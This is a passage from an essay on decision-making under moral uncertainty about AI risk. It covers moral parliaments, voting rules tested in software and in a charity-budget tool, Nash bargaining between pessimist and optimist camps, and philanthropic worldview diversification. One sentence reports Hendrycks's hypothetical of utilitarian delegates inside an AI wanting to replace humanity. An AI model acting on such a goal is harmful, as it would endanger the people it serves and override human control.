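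Newberry and Ord call the cycle a "major theoretical defect". Settling every decision in one package would remove the cycle, but nobody could negotiate such a package in practice. They defend the parliament by arguing that avoiding fanaticism almost always has some drawback. They cite a fuller form of Beckstead's argument, on which every approach to uncertainty is fanatical, timid or intransitive. If that is right, critics of the parliament have to accept fanaticism or timidity instead. But fanaticism is not the main worry in the AI dispute, so a decider who gives up transitivity there does so for protection she mostly doesn't need.

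Another difficulty is that political theorists have not agreed on a design for the ideal parliament. Newberry and Ord point out that several rival methods amount to parliaments with different rules. Following one's favourite theory amounts to letting the largest party govern alone. Maximising expected choiceworthiness amounts to a vote in which delegates score every option honestly and make no deals, and the option with the highest total wins. So anyone defending the moral parliament has to defend particular rules.

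### Voting rules in software

Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) was an early attempt to compare such rules through machine-learning experiments. They trained software agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes by harming someone else. Each agent divided its credence between a utilitarian theory, which counted all harm, and a deontological one, which counted only harm that the agent itself caused.

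Their first rule, Nash voting, gave both theories the same budget of votes to use for or against each action. The program multiplied each theory's votes by its credence and took the action with the highest total. Each theory's voting was trained to produce the best outcome by that theory's standards. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy, not to the Nash bargaining solution.) When there was a single decision to make, both theories used all their votes, so the one with more credence decided the action however many people were on the track.

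Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In one version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Pushing scored −1 under the utilitarian theory and −4 under the deontological one. Diverting scored −2 and −1 respectively, so it was the natural compromise when many lives were at stake. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never selected it, even when the credences were almost equal.

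This is the 50% threshold that Bostrom's pretended lottery was supposed to remove. The delegates in the experiment in effect knew that the largest vote would win, so the stronger one had no reason to concede anything. Two changes to the set-up softened the result. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row, without knowing the stakes of the second, the delegates learned to save votes if little was at stake in the first. When the delegates trained without knowing which opponent they would face, the compromise occasionally won. Some ignorance among the delegates therefore seems to help, but a test with delegates who believed in the lottery would be much stronger evidence.

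Ecoffet and Lehman tested an alternative, variance voting, that left no room for tactics. It rescaled each theory's scores to the same typical spread, weighted them by credence and chose the option with the highest sum, in effect averaging normalised scores. It responded to the stakes and easily found the compromise. The experimenters then added a "doomsday" button, which the utilitarian theory scored at −300 and the deontological theory at −10. The agent never pressed the button, but adding it changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The enormous loss widened the spread of the utilitarian scores, so rescaling shrank every other difference between them, a problem Nash voting did not have.

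Some such defect was inevitable, because Arrow's theorem shows that any deterministic voting rule that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options makes one voter a dictator. The experiments were modest. They used toy worlds and fixed credences, and training was unstable under Nash voting. They are useful mainly because they isolate each rule's flaws.

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, released online in 2024, lets anyone try different decision rules on a charity budget. The user fills the parliament with worldviews, each scored on how much weight it gives to things like animals, future people and avoiding risk. The delegates then assess up to 19 invented projects, and the user picks a method for combining their judgments.

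To see how much the method matters, the designers built a parliament from a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community. About two thirds of its delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates chose among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Method | How it decides | What it funded |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Follows the worldview with the most delegates | Mainly projects against global catastrophes |
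| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Averages scores by credence | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked choice | Repeatedly drops the project with the fewest first places | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Counts delegates who get at least 80% of their best possible score | A mix of causes, with little for standard global health |
| Moral Marketplace | Lets each worldview spend its own share | A very wide spread |
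| Nash bargaining | Starts from those shares and adds deals that benefit everyone | Almost the same spread |

The delegates, projects and scores were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the method. The last two rows are nearly identical because the delegates rarely found a deal. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the tool, gives a rule of thumb that each side must rate a compromise at least half as good as its own favourite. Conditional passes easily at 0.7, but according to the guide, few projects are likely to do so across the main divisions between causes.

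Suppose we apply the same voting rules to the running case, with 51 seats for pessimists and 49 for optimists. Halt wins a simple plurality vote without negotiation. It also wins under ranked choice, which eliminates Conditional first because it is nobody's favourite. Halt narrowly wins the Borda count, which scores an option by how many others it beats on each ballot minus how many beat it. Under approval voting, the result depends on the threshold. Halt wins at the tool's 80% threshold because Conditional gives each camp only 70% of its best score, but at 60% every delegate approves of Conditional and it wins. Conditional also wins in the negotiating parliament, where delegates believe a lottery will decide the vote. The guide's voting methods don't include this procedure, so the tool shows how much voting rules differ but doesn't test the one that Newberry and Ord recommend.

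The tool would also need changes before it could represent the dispute about AI risk. Its delegates differ over values and attitudes to risk, but they share the same assumptions about what each project would achieve and how likely it is to succeed. These assumptions strongly affect the results. One project, the Cassandra Fund, campaigns for safety laws against existential threats. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the assumed size of the fund's effects by ten, the fund went from a poor result to a strong one under both expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, though not under approval voting. Pessimists and optimists about AI risk would disagree about the size of those effects. In a later parliament on which animals to help, the Borda count and ranked choice both selected shrimp, but Rethink Priorities warned that the result rested on contentious assumptions, including the probability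 that each kind of animal is sentient.

### Delegates made of language models

Someone has to imagine how the delegates in a moral parliament would negotiate, and some researchers have tried using language models to do this. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) discusses an AI that would simulate a moral parliament before acting. He doesn't think this alone would make the AI safe. For example, the utilitarian delegates might want to replace humanity, and people would depend on the Kantian delegates to stop them.

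*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) sets out a design in which each delegate consists of three models. One drafts an answer from the delegate's point of view, another rewrites the other delegates' answers to make them more acceptable, and a third scores the results. The delegates are supposed to believe that proportional chances voting decides the outcome, but the procedure selects the answer with the highest credence-weighted score, which makes it closer to normalised averaging than to a vote.

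The experiment tested only the scoring, on 20 moral questions with three chatbots. Giving each answer separate scores for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics reduced the error by an average of 57%, compared with a single score for all three. This is weak evidence for parliaments, because a single score can't match three different targets and only the version with separate scores was given worked examples.

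Later systems let the models argue. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) assembled panels of AI personas to debate which patients should get scarce ventilators. He ran two debates with six personas each. Four personas were the same in both, and the other two were a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist in one debate and a Kantian and a legal adviser in the other. The personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist. Whoever picks the panel also decides which objections can come up, much like whoever chooses the seats in a parliament.

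Discussion can also change the answer even when the members have no difference of view to negotiate. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six language models, alone and in groups. The groups more readily endorsed harming someone for the greater good, even when all the members were copies of one model. Human groups shift the same way, but the factors that predict the shift in people did not explain it in the models. So if a parliament of language models changed its recommendation after a debate, the decider couldn't assume that the delegates had struck a bargain.

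The order of speaking may matter too. In a debate format from *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), two models take turns giving a verdict, and the second sees the first's answer before replying. The debate ends when they agree or after four rounds. A model that readily adopts the other's verdict could end the debate in the first round, whatever the merits of its own position. Newberry and Ord could stipulate that their delegates bargain competently and defend their theories, but anyone who builds a parliament from language models has to check that the models do this.

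## What does Nash bargaining between worldviews recommend?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt calculate how a negotiation between worldviews would end, while researchers who build delegates out of language models hope to find out by having them negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the parliament's debates and votes, keep the bargaining, and apply the solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. The inputs are each camp's values for the options, the camps' weights, and the fallback if they don't agree. These normally determine a single answer, which the parliament couldn't provide when pessimists held 80 seats and optimists 20.

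### Players, options and the product

The players in the model are the moral theories that a decider finds at all credible. Each theory assigns a number to every option. Lotteries between options count as options too, so if Halt and Conditional are available, the decider can also choose a one-in-three chance of Halt with Conditional otherwise. The number for a lottery is its expected value, so the model can't represent moral theories that treat risk differently. Maximising expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation.

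In the AI case the players are camps, and each camp calculates its expected values from its own estimates of the risk. This extends the original model, but the formula uses only the resulting numbers. For two camps, the weighted Nash bargaining solution is the option *a* that makes this product as large as possible:

(uₚ(a) − dₚ)ʷ × (uₒ(a) − dₒ)¹⁻ʷ

Here uₚ(a) is the value of option *a* to the pessimists and dₚ is the value of the fallback to them, so the first bracket is their gain from an agreement and the second is the optimists' gain. The exponent *w* is the pessimists' weight, between 0 and 1, and the optimists' weight is 1 − *w*. Each additional camp adds a bracket, and the weights still add up to 1. An option that leaves any camp below its fallback is not a candidate.

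Multiplying the gains favours options that give something to everybody. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare a deal in which two equally weighted parties gain 4 each with one in which they gain 2 and 6. Both total 8, but the products are 16 and 12, so the even deal wins.

### Why the units drop out

If the pessimists multiply all their numbers by ten, their gain from every option becomes ten times as large. Every product then grows by the same factor, 10ʷ, so the same option stays ahead. Adding a constant to their numbers also changes nothing, because it raises uₚ(a) and dₚ equally and cancels out. In the running case, dividing the pessimists' numbers by ten changed the option with the highest equal-weight average from Halt to Conditional, but the Nash answer, with each camp's worst option as its fallback, is Conditional both before and after.

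Taking the logarithm of the product gives an equivalent rule, which is to maximise

w × log(pessimists' gain) + (1 − w) × log(optimists' gain).

Nash bargaining is therefore a kind of averaging, but it averages the logarithms of the gains. A logarithm rises by the same amount whenever the gain doubles, so raising a camp's gain from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. As a gain shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit. Even a camp with only 1% of the weight therefore always gets something above its fallback, provided some option offers every camp a gain.

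Greaves points out that Nash bargaining gives almost no guidance if the decider gives any credence to a theory that values all outcomes equally. The AI equivalent would be a camp of fatalists who think the result will be the same whatever a developer does. Their gain is zero under every option, so every product is zero, and Halt, Conditional and Proceed all tie even if the fatalists hold only 1% of the weight. If we left the fatalists out, we would have to let one back in as soon as she saw a difference of one millionth between Halt and Proceed. Because the units each camp uses don't affect the result, her view would count for as much as that of an equally weighted person who thinks the choice decides between survival and extinction.

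### Nash's conditions, and the weights

Nash derived the unweighted version of the product from four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues set out. In plain words:

- Changing the scale of a party's values doesn't change the result.
- No available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for all the others.
- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that would have lost anyway doesn't change the result.

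The product is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Using unequal weights deliberately breaks the third. *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* (Gerchak, 2015) explains that researchers introduced unequal weights to reflect differences in power between negotiators, and adds that the consequences are not well understood.

Weighting the groups is clearly useful in one way, because it stops a group from gaining influence by splitting. If the pessimists, with half the weight, divide into two identical groups with 30% and 20%, the result stays the same, because *x*⁰·³ × *x*⁰·² = *x*⁰·⁵. Without weights, the split could raise their share of the influence from a half to two thirds. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies cooperation between agents in different universes, weights each type of agent by its probability, partly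 for this reason.

The fourth condition is easier to doubt. If a camp's best available result gets worse, its members may lower their expectations, and the negotiation might end differently even though nobody expected that result to win. The main alternatives to Nash's solution generally do without this condition.

### The running case

Let each camp's worst option be its fallback, so that on the rounded scale both fallbacks are 0. No actual policy is that bad for both camps, since the pessimists' worst option is Proceed and the optimists' worst is Halt, but the formula needs only the two numbers. (Other fallbacks are possible and can change the answer.)

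With equal weights, Halt and Proceed each have a weighted product of zero, because each leaves one camp with no gain. A coin toss between them gives each camp an expected 0.5, for a weighted product of 0.5. Conditional gives each camp 0.7, for a weighted product of 0.7, so Nash bargaining recommends it.

Conditional beats all the other options and all the lotteries when the pessimists' weight, *w*, is between 0.3 and 0.7, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report for the same three pairs of numbers. Adding a 1% chance of Halt to Conditional raises the pessimists' expected value from 0.7 to 0.703, an increase of three sevenths of one per cent, and lowers the optimists' from 0.7 to 0.693, a decrease of one per cent. The logarithmic form multiplies each proportional change by the camp's weight, so adding the chance of Halt is worthwhile only if three sevenths of *w* is more than 1 − *w*, which requires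 *w* above 0.7. By the same reasoning, adding a chance of Proceed is worthwhile only when *w* is below 0.3.

When the pessimists' weight *w* is above 0.7, Nash bargaining recommends a lottery between Conditional and Halt, in which the chance of Conditional is (1 − *w*)/0.3. If the pessimists have 80% of the weight, the chance is two thirds for Conditional and one third for Halt. The pessimists expect 0.8 from this lottery and the optimists expect 0.467. At 95%, the chance of Conditional is one in six, and it reaches zero only when the optimists have no weight.

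This lottery matches the deal at one end of the range open to the 80-seat parliament, where about 47 pessimists switch their votes. Their camp gets only the 0.8 it already expected, and the optimists get the whole benefit. The pessimists gain nothing because the fallback is the worst option rather than the lottery they could have relied on without a deal. Greaves uses that lottery as the fallback, which would let both camps share the benefit.

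### How much of this is bargaining?

Nash bargaining removes the original units and multiplies gains, while ordinary averaging does neither. Averaging the rescaled scores removes the units but doesn't multiply gains, so comparing all three methods separates the effects of the two changes.

| Pessimists' weight | Average of original values | Average of rescaled values | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
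| 5% | Proceed | Proceed | 1/6 Conditional, 5/6 Proceed |
| 20% | Conditional | Proceed | 2/3 Conditional, 1/3 Proceed |
| 50% | Halt | Conditional | Conditional |
| 80% | Halt | Halt | 2/3 Conditional, 1/3 Halt |
| 95% | Halt | Halt | 1/6 Conditional, 5/6 Halt |

At equal weights, rescaling alone moves the policy from Halt to Conditional, without any bargaining. Bargaining makes a difference only when one camp has more than 70% of the weight. The rescaled average then jumps to that camp's favourite, while the Nash solution shifts towards it gradually. In the 20% row, rescaling alone makes the policy riskier, and bargaining only partly offsets this.

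The two rescaled methods move away from Conditional at the same weights only because both camps give it the same score. If it were worth 0.8 to pessimists and 0.5 to optimists, the rescaled average would choose it when pessimists had between about 38% and 71% of the weight, and the Nash solution would choose it outright when they had between 50% and 80%.

Neither rescaled method responds much to how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose both camps value catastrophe at −200 rather than −20. Averaging the original values then picks Halt once pessimists hold about 3% of the weight, down from 35%. Under Nash bargaining, Conditional still wins outright until pessimists hold about 63%, down from 70%. This insensitivity is hard to avoid if the camps have no common unit, but the camps in the running case do have one.

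Greaves and Cotton-Barratt looked for an advantage over rescaled averaging in how the two methods handle hopeless options. In their example, a grant-maker is unsure whether to count the welfare of all sentient animals or only that of humans. He has four applications:

| Application | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
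| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

If he finds the two views equally credible and considers only the first three applications, averaging the rescaled scores selects disease eradication. Adding the rat study stretches the range of the first column from 10 points to 70. The other differences in that column then shrink when rescaled, as they did with the doomsday button in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, and cash narrowly wins, although nobody would fund the rat study. Nash bargaining can make the same mistake if the fallback is the worst score in each column. The rat study lowers the first column's fallback from 10 to −50, and cash wins again. Both methods avoid the problem if their scales or fallbacks are set using only options on which no Pareto improvement is possible.

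### When there are only two options

If the developer must either halt or proceed, the Nash solution is a lottery that gives each camp's preferred option a probability equal to that camp's weight. Let *q* be the chance of Halt and *w* the pessimists' weight. The pessimists' expected utility is *q* and the optimists' is 1 − *q*, so the Nash product is *q*ʷ × (1 − *q*)¹⁻ʷ, which is largest when *q* equals *w*. Pessimists with 60% of the weight therefore get a 60% chance of Halt. The result holds for any two options on which the parties disagree, as long as each party's fallback is its worse option.

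How strongly each camp feels has no effect, because every camp's two scores are 0 and 1. Greaves gives the example of a person who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is seriously wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably tell her to refrain. The Nash solution tells her to eat meat with a probability of 90%. In the same way, optimists who saw Proceed as a minor convenience would have as much influence, for their weight, as pessimists who expected it to kill everyone. (Averaging rescaled scores is no more sensitive here, and simply gives the decision to the larger camp.)

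Adding a third option such as Conditional, or negotiating over several issues at once, lets the intensity of a camp's preferences affect the result again, because the camp can then show that it minds one change much more than another. Even then, the method compares a camp's concerns only with each other, not with what another camp has at stake.

### Dividing a budget or tossing a coin for it

The two-option result also applies to dividing a budget, if each view values a donation in proportion to its size. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, who can give to a charity that fights poverty or one that helps animals. He knows exactly what each would achieve but doesn't know how to compare the two kinds of good. If he has 60% credence in the view that favours the poverty charity, the Nash solution is to give the poverty charity 60% of the money and the animal charity 40%.

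Many donors in this position feel strongly that they should divide their money. Maximising expected choiceworthiness can justify this only if returns fall as donations grow, so the example at first seems to support bargaining.

But the formula depends only on each view's expected value. If James tosses a weighted coin that gives the poverty charity a 60% chance of receiving all the money, each view's expected value is the same as under the 60–40 split. The products are therefore the same, and the rule ranks dividing the money and gambling all of it equally. People who divide their donations would not usually be just as happy to toss the coin, so Nash bargaining doesn't capture their reason for preferring the split.

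The underlying problem is that the rule is averse to risk across theories but not across states of the world. Suppose two theories are equally credible, two states are equally likely, and the fallback is worth 0. The first act is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in the first state, and the reverse in the second state. The second act is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in both states. Averaging over theories and states gives both acts 1.5. The Nash products are 1.5 for the first act and about 1.41 for the second, so the rule prefers the first. Yet either act leads to an outcome worth 2 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the first act only leaves to chance which theory assigns the higher value.

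Nash bargaining may not make AI policy more cautious, because its result depends only on each camp's expected utility. The pessimists' 0.7 for Conditional already accounts for a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, and the rule would treat a policy that gave them 0.7 for certain the same way. The rule moderates between camps, but it does not restrain a gamble that both camps find attractive in expectation.

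One defence of tossing a coin is that if thousands of donors each did so, their combined donations would be divided in about the right proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this introduces a coordination problem among donors before settling what a single uncertain donor should do. The defence also doesn't help a government that chooses an AI policy once.

Another response is to change what the theories value. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a similar donor and assumes that neither of her theories is risk-loving, meaning that on each theory a certain donation is at least as good as a gamble with the same expected donation. If the certain donation is strictly better on either theory, dividing the money beats flipping the coin. But value then rises less than proportionally with the size of a donation, which is the condition under which maximising expected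 choiceworthiness can also recommend a split.

Greaves adds that the wish to hedge is just as strong when the doubt is about facts, such as which of two charities works better, yet the Nash solution hedges only between theories. For AI risk, this makes the recommendation depend oddly on how players are counted. If an official finds the pessimists' 25% and the optimists' 0.1% equally credible, the recommendation is Halt when she counts as one player with a merged estimate of 12.55%, but Conditional when her two hypotheses count as two players, even though her evidence and values are the same in both cases.

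### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's verdict

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below averaging rescaled scores, for two main reasons. They objected to how bargaining treats compromise, including its indifference between the split and the coin. They also objected that its answer can depend on whether the decider takes several choices together or separately, with no principled way to pick. They found bargaining somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, but they weren't sure that this was a merit.

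When Greaves and Cotton-Barratt published the article in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they no longer ranked either approach above the other. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote them as calling bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still object to randomising and to the dependence on how the decider groups her choices. They hadn't solved these problems, so they seem to have softened their verdict because they gave the problems less weight.

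Kaczmarek and colleagues think both objections can be met. To avoid randomising, they suggest that the decider could work out the lottery and then adopt its most likely result. In the running case, this would select Conditional until the pessimists' weight reached 85%, and Halt above that. That threshold is almost exactly the outer limit of what the parliament could agree on. This approach would also bring back a sudden switch between policies, and optimists with 14% of the weight would get nothing.

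For budgets they choose a different fallback, in which each view's share is spent as that view recommends. A coin toss for the whole sum still has the same expected value on every view, but it no longer offers a gain on any of them, so James has no reason to give up his original split.

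## How do philanthropists split money between worldviews?

The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was dividing its money between worldviews for years before philosophers worked out a theory to justify it. It has funded work on the risks of advanced AI, charities for the global poor, and campaigns to free hens from cages. It calls this policy worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each of several worldviews that a funder finds plausible.

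### From an essay to four worldviews

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) illustrates the problem by comparing spending on people with spending on chickens. One of the best charities for the global poor could save a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns against cages could spare more than 200 hens per dollar, and if each hen's life was 25% better for two years, the equivalent of a year of hen life would cost about one cent. The campaigns are therefore 10,000 times better if the two kinds of year are equally valuable, and worthless if hens don't matter. The two causes are roughly equal only under a narrow range of views in between, so a funder who acts on a best guess will probably give everything to one of them.

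Karnofsky took seriously the case for putting all the money behind one worldview. A foundation doesn't go bankrupt if its grants achieve nothing, so it has less reason than an investor to spread its risks. He still preferred to split the money, because he thought that any of several worldviews might look best after more reflection, and that extra money behind any one of them would achieve less and less. He didn't propose specific shares, but he said they needn't be equal.

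In 2018, Open Philanthropy described how it might divide its capital among "buckets" and judge the grants from each bucket by the standards of a different worldview. The main worldviews were a long-termist one, focused on grants' effects on the distant future, and two near-termist ones, only one of which counted benefits to animals. Work on AI risk came under the long-termist bucket. The simplest scheme was to give each bucket the same amount. Karnofsky called this "blunt and unprincipled", but thought even this solved many of the problems of using a single standard.

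A better scheme would start from credence, roughly the probability that the funder would endorse a worldview after thinking about it at great length. It would also take some account of how much is at stake under each worldview. Suppose a funder has 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another, but the best grants under the second would do 1,000 times as much good if it were correct. Splitting the money by credence gives the second worldview 20%, while maximising expected value gives it essentially everything. The foundation expected to choose a split between these two but didn't say which.

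The third consideration was what the foundation called fairness agreements, which are deals that agents for the different worldviews would have made earlier, when they knew less, and that the funder now honours. For example, an agent for the long term and an agent for the near term might have negotiated before either knew how dangerous this century would be. They might have agreed to move money to the long-termist bucket if the risk of permanent collapse within 100 years turned out to be above some level, and to the near-termist buckets if it was below some lower level. Each would have expected to gain, because the money would go to each side when that side could do most with it. By the same reasoning, if 99% of the world's philanthropy already followed one of two equally appealing views, the funder might favour the other.

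It's hard to see how this would work between AI pessimists and optimists. Agents who differ only in what they care about can use the same risk estimate. But the sceptical and concerned groups in the FRI study disagreed about the risk itself, by a factor of more than 100, so they would also disagree about whether the extra money was due. They would need to tie the agreement to something both could observe.

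Finally, the foundation wanted some buckets for practical reasons. It expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and for policy work, partly to attract good staff and advisers. About 10% of its capital would go to "straightforward charity", which helps poor people in ways that need no speculative argument, and at least half of the total would go to long-termist causes. These numbers were judgment calls. Karnofsky thought that less than 1% for straightforward charity was clearly too little, more than 50% was clearly too much, and around 10% seemed reasonable. The plan was for staff to write down their preferred allocations and compare them, and then the funders of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the capital, would decide.

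The current statement of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. The foundation generally allocates money according to how credible or well supported it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that this won't maximise its impact by any single standard. It says it has no precise formula, and the statement gives no credences, so an outsider couldn't use it to work out what each area should receive. Both the 2018 plan and the current statement leave much more to judgment than Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest when they describe the foundation's giving as apparently proportional to credence.

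The list doesn't include AI optimism and AI pessimism as separate worldviews, but a funder could still end up spending its catastrophic-risk money on slowing AI down and its scientific-progress money on speeding it up.

### Which arguments support a proportional split?

The simplest argument for splitting money between worldviews is diminishing returns. Like most of the arguments for splitting, it has little to do with credence. Karnofsky guessed that in a field like AI risk or farm animal welfare, beyond a certain point, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum does 5 units of good if spent on the best and 1 unit if spent on any other. Spending ten such sums on the best worldview would then do 10 units of good, while spending one on each would do 14. Concentrating does more good only if the best worldview is more than nine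 times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky recognised this limit, which matters because advocates of reducing extinction risk often claim an advantage of several orders of magnitude.

Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in a theory that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. In Lloyd's worked version, according to each theory, a dollar to the cause it favours does five times as much good as a dollar to the other. The table below compares five rules for splitting the donor's money, first in this case and then with either her credences or the stakes changed. The first number in each pair is the percentage that goes to global health.

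| Rule | Credences 60–40 | Credences 90–10 | Credences 60–40, climate theory claims 100 times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, constant returns | 100–0 | 100–0 | 0–100 |
| Expected value, diminishing returns | 59–41 | 85–15 | 10–90 |
| Minimax regret | 50–50 | 50–50 | 1–99 |
| Risk aversion (logarithmic) | 65–35 | 100–0 | 65–35 |
| Proportional split | 60–40 | 90–10 | 60–40 |

The second row assumes that Karnofsky's rate holds at every level of spending. The split is close to the donor's credences in the first two columns only because the stakes are similar across the theories. When the stakes are 100 times as high under one theory, that theory gets 90% of the money even though she gives it only 40% credence.

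The minimax regret rule chooses the split whose worst possible shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Suppose a donor gives a fraction *x* of her budget to global health and the rest to climate. If the health theory is right, she loses 4 units for each dollar spent on climate, so her regret is 4(1 − *x*) per dollar of budget. If the climate theory is right, her regret is 4*x*. The two are equal when *x* is one half, so she splits the budget evenly whatever her credences. If the stakes under the climate theory are said to be 100 times higher, her regret when that theory is right becomes 400*x*, and the best split gives health only about 1%. The rule therefore justifies dividing the budget, but it lets a camp raise its share by claiming that more is at stake, which fixed shares were supposed to prevent. It also requires the donor to put an upper limit on how good each cause could be, and for causes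 like extinction prevention any such limit is largely arbitrary.

A risk-averse donor counts each further unit of good for less than the one before. If she maximises the expected logarithm of the good she does, multiplying one theory's values by 100 does not change her split, just as changing units does not change the Nash solution. Her split would match her credences exactly if each theory's top-ranked charity had no value under the other theory. Here each has some value under the other theory, so the split is 65–35, and at 90% credence the whole budget goes to health. So risk aversion leads to proportional shares only under special assumptions about the donor's attitude to risk and about the causes.

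Risk aversion is also an odd attitude for an altruist. Suppose a donor can either take a 60% chance of helping two people or help one of them, chosen by coin toss, for certain. Both people would prefer the gamble, since it gives each a 60% chance of help instead of 50%. A sufficiently risk-averse donor would choose the certain option anyway. Karnofsky wanted the foundation to be neutral about this kind of risk, so it can't use the argument from risk aversion.

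It's harder to derive specific shares from the remaining arguments. If two worldviews have no common unit of value, the funder can't use the expected-value rules in the table, but she doesn't have to split the money in proportion to her credences either. She could give every worldview the same amount, as in Karnofsky's simplest scheme. Coefficient Giving considers this incommensurability its strongest reason for diversifying, and concedes that the claim is controversial.

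A different kind of argument uses the veil of ignorance. Karnofsky imagines people with different values negotiating before any of them knows who will become rich. They might agree that whoever ends up far richer than the rest must fund everyone's most important causes until returns diminish sharply. Under his assumption about returns, the rich person would lose only about half of what she could have achieved by her own standards, while the others would gain enormously. This supports giving something to every cause the parties care about. The amounts depend on where returns diminish, and perhaps on who takes part in the negotiation, but not on the rich person's own credence in the other views.

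Option value is a reason to fund work in several fields. A foundation that already has staff and contacts in a field can expand there quickly if it changes its mind about which worldview is best. It therefore has reason to spend enough in each field to hire good people, and that may take as much money for a worldview with 10% credence as for one with 40%.

Open Philanthropy also thought that a funder should take exceptional opportunities even when its favoured standard ranks them lower. In its example, ordinary human-focused grants improve one year of human life for $500, and cage-free campaigns do 2,500 times as much good per dollar if the funder values a chicken's year at 0.5% of a human's. A new opportunity would improve two million human years for $1 million, which is 1,000 times better than the usual human-focused grant but less than half as good as the campaigns. Karnofsky found it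 intuitive to fund it anyway. This intuition supports flexible shares, since the human-focused bucket should be able to grow when such an opportunity appears.

### Treating shares as property

Plant distinguishes splitting money within a worldview from splitting it between worldviews. A utilitarian who funds AI safety until the best projects run out, and then switches to poverty, is splitting within one worldview and needs no theory of moral uncertainty to do it. Plant wanted to justify splitting between worldviews even where one of them gives no reason to diversify. He proposed imagining an agent for each moral theory and giving that agent a share of the donor's money and time in proportion to the donor's credence in the theory. If the agents want the same thing, they fund it together. If their aims are unrelated, each spends its own share, and if their aims conflict, they may find a compromise.

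*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* turns this into an economic model. Each imagined agent owns its share, may spend it in any way open to the donor, and may make contracts with the others. Lloyd motivates the model by comparing moral uncertainty to scarcity. A donor with unlimited money could fully fund both global health and climate work, so her moral uncertainty wouldn't matter. Societies deal with scarcity by deciding who owns what and letting people trade, so he suggests doing the same with the donor's theories.

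In the 60–40 case, neither agent can offer the other anything, so each spends its own share and the donor splits her money 60–40. Lloyd shows that other methods don't reliably give this result. Following the theory with the most credence sends everything to global health, as does maximising expected choiceworthiness with his numbers. Nash bargaining matches the proportional split when both theories value money at a constant rate, as in James's case. But suppose the health theory is risk-averse and values a share *h* of the budget at √*h*, while the climate theory still values money at a constant rate. If the fallback is a lottery that gives health everything with 60% probability, the Nash solution gives health only about half the money, because a risk-averse bargainer will accept less to avoid the chance of getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why the donor's split should depend on risk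 aversion, and it doesn't if each agent already owns its share.

Lloyd also considers whether splitting appeals to people only because of a bias. Investors often divide their savings evenly across the funds they are offered, so many put four fifths of their money in bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, and four fifths in stocks when the numbers are reversed. People in experiments also split in proportion to probability when they are unsure about facts. Lloyd thinks both habits look irrational on reflection. But he says his intuition for splitting proportionally under moral doubt survives reflection much better, and that moral doubt differs from factual doubt in important ways.

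This is a serious problem for applying his theory to AI risk. The donor in his theory knows exactly what each charity will achieve and is uncertain only about what matters. The FRI groups disagreed mainly about what will happen, and he thinks proportional splitting is probably a mistake under that kind of uncertainty.

The running case shows how much value the mistake would lose. Suppose Proceed is going ahead, and an official with one budget gives equal credence to the pessimists' 25% risk and the optimists' 0.1%. Spending the whole budget on safety would cut the risk by a tenth. Since catastrophe is 21 points worse than success, this is worth 0.525 to pessimists and 0.002 to optimists, or 0.26 on average. Spending it all on spreading the benefits of AI would be worth 0.05 on either view. If returns are constant, she should spend everything on safety as long as she gives the pessimists at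 least 10% credence. Splitting the money equally achieves only about 0.16, so she loses 40% of the expected value by a standard that both camps accept.

### The argument in *Ergo*

Kaczmarek and colleagues developed the property model further in a 2025 article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*. The article starts with the example of Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money according to her credence in each theory, and that many people would agree. But for three reasons, they don't think dividing by credence can be the whole theory.

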